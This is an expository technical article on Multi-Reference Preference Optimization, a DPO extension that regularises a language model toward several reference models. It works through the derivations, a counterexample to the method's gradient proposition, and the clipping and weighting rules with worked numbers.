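# Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO)

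## What the reference model does in DPO, and why one might want several

Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO) is a method for training a language model on preferences between pairs of answers while keeping it close to several existing language models. Le, Tran and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia and ServiceNow Research described it in a May 2024 preprint, *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, and published a revised version in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in April 2025. MRPO extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that keeps the trained model close to one existing model, called the reference. In DPO, the reference supplies one number for each training example, and what a second or third reference could add depends on how DPO uses that number.

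### Preference pairs, rewards and the pull towards a reference

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model being trained is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and $\pi_\theta$ denotes the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$.

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In one pair from the MRPO experiments, the prompt is a question about the three primary colors. The preferred response names red, blue and yellow and explains why they count as primary, while the rejected response is "Red, Yellow, and Green." These judgements come from people or, in many public datasets, from a strong language model.

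The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The DPO derivation uses the fact that adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

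In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's distribution differs from the reference's by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy puts probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from before preference training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is kept close to it.

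The pull toward the reference can also limit improvement, since the reference is the model that training is meant to improve on. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this trade-off by running DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models at several values of $\beta$. Weakening the pull by lowering $\beta$ helped both models up to a point, beyond which performance dropped quickly. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, the model built on Mistral 7B rose from 14.03 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 16.25 at 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at 0.005. The other model, Tulu 2, peaked at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005.

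### From the objective to the DPO loss

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage that is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with both by solving the objective on paper first. For any one prompt, the objective above equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

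The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and does not depend on $\pi$. The maximum is therefore where the KL term is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is the reference with each response's probability scaled up or down exponentially according to its reward.

This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. But one can solve it for the reward:

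$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

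$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big), \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $i$ is $w$ or $l$, and $\hat r_i$, the implicit reward of the response $y_i$, is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for $y_i$ to the reference's. Minimising the loss is ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of pairs, with no reward model and no sampling from the policy.

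### The reference as a bar for each pair

A regrouping of the four log-probabilities, which Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use in their analysis, separates the policy from the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big), \qquad \Delta = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

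Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-ratio, which training can change, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference log-ratio, which stays fixed. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, describe $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as a constant offset for each example, determined entirely by the reference. The loss uses nothing else from the reference, so the probabilities it gives to all other responses have no effect. The implicit reward of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one exactly when $\Delta_\theta$ is greater than $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, call the difference $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the preference margin and show that the factor $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$ scales the gradient, so a pair with a large positive margin hardly affects training any more.

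Suppose a policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35. Its log-ratio is −5, so it makes the rejected response more likely. The table compares this policy with three possible references, with $\beta = 0.1$. The last column gives the ideal policy's log-ratio if 80% of raters prefer $y_w$.

| Reference log-ratio | β × margin | Loss | Gradient factor | Ideal policy log-ratio |
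|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (copy of the policy) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | +8.9 |
| +15 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | +28.9 |
| −25 | +2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −11.1 |

The first row is the standard case. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair starts on its bar, with the same loss and gradient factor, regardless of how well the reference ranks the two responses. With a different reference, the losses and gradient factors can differ between pairs from the first step. When the reference log-ratio is +15, the policy starts well below the bar and the gradient factor is large. When it is −25, the policy starts far above the bar, the loss is close to zero, and the pair has little effect even though the policy ranks the responses incorrectly.

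Longer training does not remove the difference. By the closed-form optimum, the ideal log-ratio is the reference's own plus a shift that depends on the raters:

$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. At 80% and $\beta = 0.1$ the shift is 13.9, enough to correct a reference at −5 and too little for one at −25. Chen and colleagues derive this relation and also prove that even mild ranking errors in the reference can make it very hard for DPO to put the ranking right. Such errors are common. Part of the reason is length: preferred responses tend to be longer, and each extra token lowers a response's total probability. Cha and Cho describe an extreme case, in which the preferred behaviour has almost vanished from the reference. The bar is then so low that the gradient fades before the policy has learned the behaviour.

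"Preference accuracy" can therefore mean two things. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference. The other measure is the share on which the policy itself gives the preferred response a higher probability. For the Mistral model at $\beta = 0.1$, Liu and colleagues found 71.8% by the first measure and 49.5% by the second, up from 43.5% before training. Under the first measure, two methods with different references have to exceed different thresholds on the same test pair.

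Because the reference model is frozen, its log-probabilities for the training pairs can be computed and stored before training, so a large reference need not run alongside a small policy. The reference can also use a different tokenizer from the policy, because the loss uses only the total log-probability of each response. This makes it feasible to use reference models from other families.

### Several references in one objective

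Le and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and replace its KL term with a weighted sum, one term for each of $K$ references:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{k}\big), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k = 1$$

The reference weights $\alpha_k$ set how strongly each reference model pulls the policy towards it, relative to the others. The policy can start as a copy of only one reference, the initialising reference, so it already differs from the others when training begins.

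The idea has a precursor in reinforcement learning by some of the same researchers. In *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region*, Le, George and colleagues (2022) worked on agents for games and simulated robots. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep each new policy near the previous one. When the previous policy is poor, this constraint keeps pulling new policies back towards the same local optimum. The researchers therefore added a second KL term towards a "virtual policy", a weighted combination of past policies held in memory. On three classical control tasks, their method had the best mean score of the six methods compared, though by small margins. On a lunar-landing task, for example, it scored 267 and the runner-up scored 260.

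The MRPO paper cites this work as evidence that several constraints can work better than one, but the two settings have important differences. The past policies were snapshots of a single network, whereas MRPO's references may differ in architecture, size and training data. The KL terms ran in the opposite direction, averaging over the old policies' actions instead of the new policy's. The agent's estimated returns also showed which of the two constraints should get more weight, a signal that a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't contain.

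Le and colleagues give two reasons for wanting several references in language model training. One is that different models excel at different inputs, so a combination should do well over a wider range of data and tasks. For example, a model that is good at mathematics could provide a sensible baseline in the loss for mathematical pairs that the initialising reference misranks. The other is that many candidates are available, since open-source developers keep releasing models trained on different data. Liu and colleagues provide some independent support for looking beyond the usual reference. When they replaced it with a more capable model, DPO sometimes improved, but only when the new reference was similar to the model in training. However, they used one reference at a time, and the need for similarity is in some tension with a method meant to use diverse references.

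The objective also limits how far the references' strengths can add up, because it heavily penalizes a good answer that only one of them makes likely. The penalty on a response is $\beta\sum_k \alpha_k \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k)$, and a single reference that makes the response very improbable can dominate the sum. For example, with two equally weighted references and $\beta = 0.1$, if the policy and one reference both give a response a log-probability of −40 and the other reference gives it −140, the penalty is 5 units of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, more than 99% of raters prefer a response whose reward is 5 units higher than the alternative's.

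The other reason is regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Le and colleagues expect diverse constraints to make the policy less prone to overfitting and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without the quality the score should measure. This is plausible for small datasets, where a policy can easily memorise the pairs. But the weights add up to one, so the total coefficient on the penalty is still $\beta$. Any extra protection has to come from where the references pull the policy, and a single well-chosen reference might do as well. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, later went further and suggested treating the reference merely as a check on grammatical coherence.

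One of three obstacles to turning this objective into a usable loss was that the DPO derivation starts from a closed-form optimum, and Le and colleagues saw no way to derive an exact one with several KL terms. They instead optimised a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a loss with one virtual reference built from all the reference models. A 2025 paper, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, later gave the exact solution.

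References can also disagree widely. Le and colleagues report that models from different families can give the same input log-probabilities that differ by hundreds. If a disagreement of 100 carries over to the reference log-ratio, at $\beta = 0.1$ it shifts the sigmoid's argument by 10. A pair that would have started with a loss of 0.69 starts with a loss of about 10 or almost zero, depending on the direction of the shift, and training can become unstable.

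The last obstacle is choosing the weights. With one reference, a developer has only $\beta$ to tune, but $K$ references add $K-1$ free weights, and testing each combination takes a separate training run. The best weights may also vary between preference pairs if the reference models are strong on different inputs.

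## Combining several reference models into one loss

Le and colleagues say the exact optimum of the multi-reference objective is challenging to derive because every KL term is nonlinear in the policy, so they work with a lower bound.

### A lower bound and its harmonic mean

All the KL terms average over responses drawn from the same policy, so the whole objective is one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

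The difficulty is the weighted sum of logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. For the ratios in the objective, this means

$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y\mid x)} \;\le\; \log\sum_{k}\alpha_k\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y\mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the larger penalty. Using it gives a lower bound on the objective, so any policy scores at least as well on the original objective as on the new one. It also simplifies the algebra, since $\pi(y\mid x)$ is now a common factor in the sum:

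$$\log\sum_{k}\alpha_k\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) = \Big(\sum_{k}\frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y\mid x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

The penalty now has the same form as with a single reference, with $\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the virtual reference. Its value for each response is the weighted harmonic mean of the references' probabilities, which is the reciprocal of the weighted average of their reciprocals.

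From here the DPO derivation applies unchanged. The optimum of the lower bound is $\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ divided by a normaliser, and the loss for one preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MRPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \tilde\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where $\tilde\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the virtual reference's log-ratio, the log of its value for $y_w$ minus the log of its value for $y_l$.

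The virtual reference's probabilities usually add up to less than one, because a harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. This does no harm, because the normaliser corrects for it and then cancels from the loss. If all the references are identical, the loss is the DPO loss.

The bound is tight when the references nearly agree and loosens as they disagree more. For two equally weighted references whose log-probabilities for a response differ by $d$, the new penalty exceeds the true one by $\beta\log\cosh(d/2)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the excess is 0.01 units of reward when $d = 1$ and 0.93 units when $d = 20$. The approximation is therefore poor when the references differ a lot, which is the case that motivates using several of them.

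### The exact solution

An exact solution exists, and it takes less work than the bound. Splitting each logarithm of a ratio into a difference gives

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y\mid x)} = \Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\Big)\log\pi(y\mid x) - \sum_k\alpha_k\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y\mid x)$$

The weights sum to one, so $\log\pi$ appears exactly once, as it does with a single reference. The other sum is a fixed number for each response. The nonlinear part of the objective is thus the same as in ordinary RLHF, and the right-hand side equals

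$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\prod_k \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}}$$

The denominator is the weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities. Aminian and colleagues published this solution in 2025, in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. They divide the geometric mean by its sum over all responses, $F(x)$, to get a proper distribution $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The $K$ divergences then collapse into one:

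$$\sum_k\alpha_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \log F(x)$$

Since $F(x)$ is at most one, $-\log F(x)$ is a nonnegative penalty for disagreement between the references, and it is the same for every policy. The best policy for the original objective is $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with each response's probability scaled by $\exp(r/\beta)$. MRPO's ideal policy scores lower on this objective by $\beta$ times the KL divergence from MRPO's policy to the best one.

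In a DPO loss, $F(x)$ cancels, and the reference log-ratio becomes the weighted average of the references' own log-ratios:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}^k$$

A developer who has stored each reference's log-probabilities only needs to average them.

Aminian and colleagues also show that a policy learned from $n$ comparisons falls short of the optimum on the regularised objective by an amount of order $1/n$, if rewards are bounded and the references cover the relevant responses well enough.

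The geometric mean gives a response zero probability if any reference does, so the best policy can produce only responses that every reference allows. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability, but one very low probability still lowers the mean sharply. Aminian and colleagues show that when the arguments of each KL term are swapped, as in the 2022 reinforcement learning method that preceded MRPO, the virtual reference is the ordinary weighted average. This average allows any response that at least one reference allows.

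The paper also shows that the best value the multi-reference objective can reach is never higher than the weighted average of the best values with each reference alone. It notes that one could choose the weights for each prompt by maximising this best value. Under that rule, a mixture can never achieve a higher value than the best single reference, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest member. But the objective depends on closeness to the references as well as reward, so this doesn't establish that a single reference leads to better answers.

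### Why the weights hardly matter in the harmonic mean

Suppose a response has a log-probability of −120 under reference A and −100 under reference B. The table shows its log-probability under the virtual reference for three choices of weight.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Harmonic mean (MRPO) | Geometric mean (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −119.3 | −110.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −117.7 | −102.0 |
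| 0.01 | 0.99 | −115.4 | −100.2 |

The harmonic mean stays near A's value even when B has 99% of the weight. The reciprocal of A's probability is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as large as the reciprocal of B's, so it dominates the sum. A weight of $\alpha$ on A raises the result above A's value by only $\log(1/\alpha)$. The harmonic mean reaches −110 only when A's weight falls to about 0.000045.

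Even this small effect can cancel in the loss, which uses only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose A assigns log-probabilities of −120 to the preferred response and −110 to the rejected one, while B assigns −100 and −105. A ranks the pair wrongly, with a log-ratio of −10, and B ranks it correctly, with a log-ratio of +5. At equal weights, the harmonic virtual reference has a log-ratio of −10.0 and the geometric one −2.5. Moving 90% of the weight to B changes the harmonic log-ratio only to −9.9, but raises the geometric one to +3.5. A's low probabilities dominate the harmonic mean for both responses, so changing the weights shifts both log-probabilities by nearly the same amount, and the shift almost cancels in the difference.

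In this example, the MRPO loss is close to plain DPO with A as the reference. A's influence comes from the overall level of its probabilities, which has little to do with how well it judges answers. Le and colleagues attribute such differences in level to architecture, pretraining and tokenizers. This weakens the case for adding a specialist reference, because if a mathematics model gives both responses much higher probabilities than the initialising reference does, the mathematics model's ranking of them barely affects the loss.

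These figures describe the loss as derived. In practice, MRPO first clips the references' log-probabilities to bring them closer together, which reduces the effect. But the lower probability still dominates when the log-probabilities differ by a few units. With equal weights and a gap of 5, for example, the log of the harmonic mean is 0.7 above the lower log-probability and 4.3 below the higher one.

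### Multi-DPO

A simpler way to use several references is to compute a separate DPO loss for each and add them up. Le and colleagues call this Multi-DPO, and Wu and Echarghaoui call it MDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Multi\text{-}DPO}} = -\sum_{k}\alpha_k\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}^k)\big)$$

Multi-DPO, which Le and colleagues describe as the naive approach, is closely related to the exact solution. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the Multi-DPO loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, which is the DPO loss with the geometric virtual reference. Both losses depend on each reference only through its log-ratio, so a model that gives uniformly low probabilities gains no extra influence.

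The example pair shows how much this can matter. With equal weights, $\beta = 0.1$ and 80% of raters preferring $y_w$, the following log-ratios minimise each loss for that pair.

| Loss | Policy log-ratio at the minimum |
|---|---|
| DPO with A alone | +3.9 |
| MRPO, without clipping | +3.9 |
| DPO with the geometric mean | +11.4 |
| Multi-DPO | +13.0 |
| DPO with B alone | +18.9 |

Multi-DPO overshoots the exact answer by 1.6 and MRPO undershoots it by 7.5.

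### Proposition 2 and a counterexample

Le and colleagues nevertheless give a theoretical argument for preferring MRPO. For any one pair, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, raising the log-probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$. They differ only in a scaling factor. Let

$$d_k = \beta\,(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}^k - \Delta_\theta)$$

The term $d_k$ is positive when the implicit reward measured against reference $k$ ranks the pair wrongly. Multi-DPO's factor is $\sum_k\alpha_k\,\sigma(d_k)$, and MRPO's is $\sigma\big(\beta(\tilde\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \Delta_\theta)\big)$, where $\tilde\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the log-ratio of the harmonic virtual reference.

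Le and colleagues' Proposition 2 assumes that the references are close enough for all the $d_k$ to have the same sign. Under this assumption, MRPO's gradient is at least as large as Multi-DPO's if no $d_k$ is negative, and at most as large if none is positive. They conclude that MRPO corrects wrongly ranked pairs faster and adjusts correctly ranked pairs more gently, which should stabilise training and reduce overfitting.

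The proposition is false as stated. The counterexample below is unpublished, but readers can repeat the calculation. It uses $\beta = 0.1$ and two equally weighted references, A and B. The policy and both references give $y_l$ the same probability. The policy and A also give $y_w$ the same probability, but B gives it a probability $e^{10}$ times as high.

Then $d_A = 0$ and $d_B = 0.1 \times 10 = 1$. Neither is negative, so MRPO should have the larger factor. Multi-DPO's factor is

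$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(0) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(1) = 0.250 + 0.366 = 0.616$$

For MRPO, the rejected response contributes nothing, because the policy and both references agree on it. The preferred response contributes $-0.1\times\log\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e^{-10}\big) = 0.069$, so the factor is

$$\sigma(0.069) = 0.517$$

MRPO corrects the pair more slowly. The policy gives the preferred response far less probability than B does, but the harmonic mean stays near A's lower value, so most of B's information is lost.

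The failure also occurs when $d_A$ is not zero. If A gives $y_w$ a probability $e$ times the policy's, both $d_k$ are positive, and the factors are 0.542 for MRPO and 0.628 for Multi-DPO. A smaller disagreement between the references can also produce the failure. If B's multiple in the original setup is reduced from $e^{10}$ to $e$, MRPO's factor is still slightly smaller, at 0.509 against 0.512. The other half of the proposition fails in the mirrored example, where the references disagree about $y_l$ instead of $y_w$. MRPO's factor is then 0.483 and Multi-DPO's is 0.384, so MRPO makes the larger update when it should make the smaller one according to the proposition.

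In other cases the inequality does hold. Suppose the policy matches both references on $y_w$ and matches A on $y_l$, but B gives $y_l$ only $e^{-10}$ times the policy's probability. The values of $d_k$ are again 0 and 1, and Multi-DPO's factor is again 0.616, but MRPO's rises to 0.717 because B now has the lower probability and dominates the harmonic mean. Which loss has the larger gradient depends on whether the reference that disagrees with the policy gives a higher or lower probability than the other reference.

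### Where the proof fails

In the appendix of Le and colleagues' preprint, the proof for wrongly ranked pairs starts from a true inequality with Multi-DPO's factor on the right-hand side, then rewrites the left-hand side until it becomes MRPO's factor. The table shows the value of the left-hand side at each step for the counterexample, while the right-hand side stays at 0.616.

| Step in the proof | Left-hand side |
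|---|---|
| Apply σ to the weighted average of the $d_k$ | 0.622 |
| Replace averages of logarithms with logarithms of averages | 0.717 |
| Apply Jensen's inequality again, to the $y_w$ term | 0.483 |
| Replace $1/\alpha_k$ with $\alpha_k$ | 0.517 |

The error is in the third row, where the proof makes this replacement, with all probabilities taken for $y_w$:

$$\log\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k}{\pi_\theta} \quad\longrightarrow\quad -\log\sum_k\frac{\pi_\theta}{\alpha_k\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k}$$

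For positive numbers $t_k$, the sum $\sum_k t_k$ is never smaller than $1/\sum_k(1/t_k)$. Setting $t_k = \alpha_k\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k/\pi_\theta$ shows that the new term is never larger than the old one. Replacing the old term can therefore reduce the larger side of the inequality, so the inequality may no longer hold. In the example, the term multiplied by $\beta$ drops from 0.93 to −0.07. The last step raises the left-hand side again, but not by enough to restore the inequality.

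No later appendix corrects the argument. Le and colleagues restate the proposition in terms of gradient magnitudes in their AAAI paper and refer to Appendix A.2 for the proof, but the proceedings version has no appendix. As of February 2026, the preprint had not been revised since its first version in May 2024. No other proof could establish the proposition as stated, because the counterexample satisfies its assumptions.

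The first step of the proof is sound, however, and it establishes the same claim for the geometric mean. The sigmoid curves downwards above zero and upwards below it, so $\sigma(\sum_k\alpha_k d_k)$ is at least $\sum_k\alpha_k\sigma(d_k)$ when all the $d_k$ are non-negative, and at most $\sum_k\alpha_k\sigma(d_k)$ when none is positive. The weighted average $\sum_k\alpha_k d_k$ is the argument of the sigmoid in a DPO loss with the geometric virtual reference. The exact solution therefore has the property that Le and colleagues wanted for MRPO, although its advantage over Multi-DPO in the example is small, at 0.622 against 0.616. Whether MRPO itself trains better than Multi-DPO has to be tested empirically, and Le and colleagues report the opposite result from Wu and Echarghaoui.

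## Clipping and weighting the reference models

Training on the MRPO loss as derived is unstable when the second reference comes from a different model family. Le and colleagues saw the loss climb as high as 10 and occasionally to infinity. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so differences between models add up. Two models that differ by half a unit per token on average differ by 150 units on a 300-token response.

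A virtual reference far from the policy's starting point distorts how much each preference pair counts, but it can't cause an unlimited update because the gradient factor never exceeds 1. The infinite losses may come from overflow. The harmonic mean depends on the ratio between the references' probabilities, and 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent a ratio above about $e^{88}$.

MRPO therefore uses clipped trust-region optimization (CTRO) to keep the other references near the initialising one, and adaptive reference weighting coefficients (ARWC) to set the reference weights separately for each pair.

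### The two formulas

Call the initialising reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^1$. For every other reference $k$, CTRO replaces the log-probability of a response with

$$\log\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{k} = \min\Big(\max\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{k},\ (1+\epsilon)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1}\big),\ (1-\epsilon)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1}\Big)$$

Log-probabilities are negative, so $(1+\epsilon)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^1$ is the lower edge of the band. Clipping moves any value outside the band to the nearer edge and leaves other values unchanged.

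The width $\epsilon$ differs between the two responses:

$$\epsilon(y\mid x) = \epsilon_{\max}\,\frac{\big|\sum_k\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y\mid x)\big|}{\big|\sum_k\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y_w\mid x)\big| + \big|\sum_k\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y_l\mid x)\big|}$$

The two widths sum to $\epsilon_{\max}$, and the less probable response gets the larger one. Le and colleagues reason that training should stay close to the reference when the log-probability is high, because the reference is then reliable, and can explore more when it is low. But the less probable response is often just the longer one, even when the models assign each word a high probability.

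Clipping limits how far the sigmoid's argument can be from zero at the first training step. A harmonic mean lies between the smallest and largest values it averages, so the virtual reference also stays inside the clipping band. The argument's magnitude is therefore at most $\beta\,\epsilon_{\max}$ times the larger magnitude of the initialising reference's two log-probabilities. With $\beta$ and $\epsilon_{\max}$ both set to 0.1, this limit is 1.2 if the larger magnitude is 120 and 6 if it is 600, so the argument can still start far from zero for long responses.

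ARWC weights each reference by how sharply it separates the two responses:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\big|\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^k(y_l\mid x)\big|}{\sum_{i}\big|\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^i(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^i(y_l\mid x)\big|}$$

The formula uses the unclipped log-probabilities. It assumes that a reference model that ranks a pair wrongly will not do so by a wide margin.

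### One pair worked through

Suppose the initialising reference assigns log-probabilities of −120 to the preferred response and −80 to the rejected one, while the second reference assigns −100 and −90. Both models rank the pair wrongly, the first by 40 and the second by 10. Let $\epsilon_{\max}$ and $\beta$ both be 0.1.

The log-probabilities of the preferred response sum to −220 and those of the rejected response to −170, so the clipping widths are 0.056 and 0.044. The band for the preferred response runs from −126.8 to −113.2, and clipping lowers the second reference's −100 to −113.2. The band for the rejected response runs from −83.5 to −76.5, and clipping raises the second reference's −90 to −83.5. The weights are 40/50 = 0.8 for the initialising reference and 10/50 = 0.2 for the second.

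The harmonic mean then gives −119.8 for the preferred response and −82.0 for the rejected one. The reference log-ratio rises from −40 to −37.8, almost entirely because the rejected response's value falls.

The policy's log-ratio starts at −40, which is 2.2 below the reference log-ratio, whereas in DPO the two start equal. The initial loss is 0.81, against 0.69 for DPO. The gradient factor is 0.555 instead of 0.5, so the first update has the same direction as DPO's but is 11% larger. The table gives the same quantities for the other values of $\epsilon_{\max}$ that Le and colleagues tried.

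| ε_max | Second reference after clipping | Virtual log-ratio | First gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | −120 and −80 | −40.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | −119.3 and −80.3 | −39.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −113.2 and −83.5 | −37.8 | 0.56 |
| 1 | −100 and −90 | −31.4 | 0.70 |
| No clipping | −100 and −90 | −31.4 | 0.70 |

At $\epsilon_{\max} = 1$ the band is so wide that the rule has no effect on this pair.

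Here the two references are only 10 to 20 units apart. When they differ by hundreds, clipping can reverse the second reference's contribution. Suppose the second model gives −200 to the preferred response and −300 to the rejected one, so it ranks the pair correctly by 100 units. Without clipping, the virtual log-ratio would be about +100 and the loss would start at 14. With clipping at 0.1, both values move to the lower edges of their bands, −125.5 and −84.3, because the second model gives both responses lower probabilities than the initialising reference does. The virtual log-ratio becomes −41.1, slightly below the initialising reference's own −40. The gradient factor is then 0.47, so the push towards the preferred response is weaker than in DPO, even though the second reference ranks the pair correctly.

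### Testing the clipping rule

Le and colleagues tested the band on S3, a small mathematics dataset with 2,178 training pairs and 242 test pairs. The policy was Llama 2 7B Chat. The second reference was either a Mistral 7B model or a version of Llama given supervised training on the Alpaca dataset. Each figure is the mean test accuracy over five runs.

| ε_max | Second reference: Llama tuned on Alpaca | Second reference: Mistral |
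|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| No clipping | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Without clipping, adding Mistral made the result worse than guessing. The high losses occurred in the two Mistral settings with $\epsilon_{\max}$ of 1 or more. With the related Llama model, training was stable at every setting, but accuracy without clipping was below DPO's, so clipping seems to do more than prevent unstable training. With both models, the second reference helped most when clipping kept its influence small.

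Le and colleagues conclude that diverse references are better, since using Mistral as a reference gained 7 points and using the related model gained only 2. Their main DPO runs on S3 had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the 2-point gain could easily be noise. Liu and colleagues, however, found that a new reference helped only when it resembled the model being trained, as when a Mistral model had another Mistral model as its reference. The findings may be compatible, because clipping at 0.1 removes most of the difference between Mistral and Llama.

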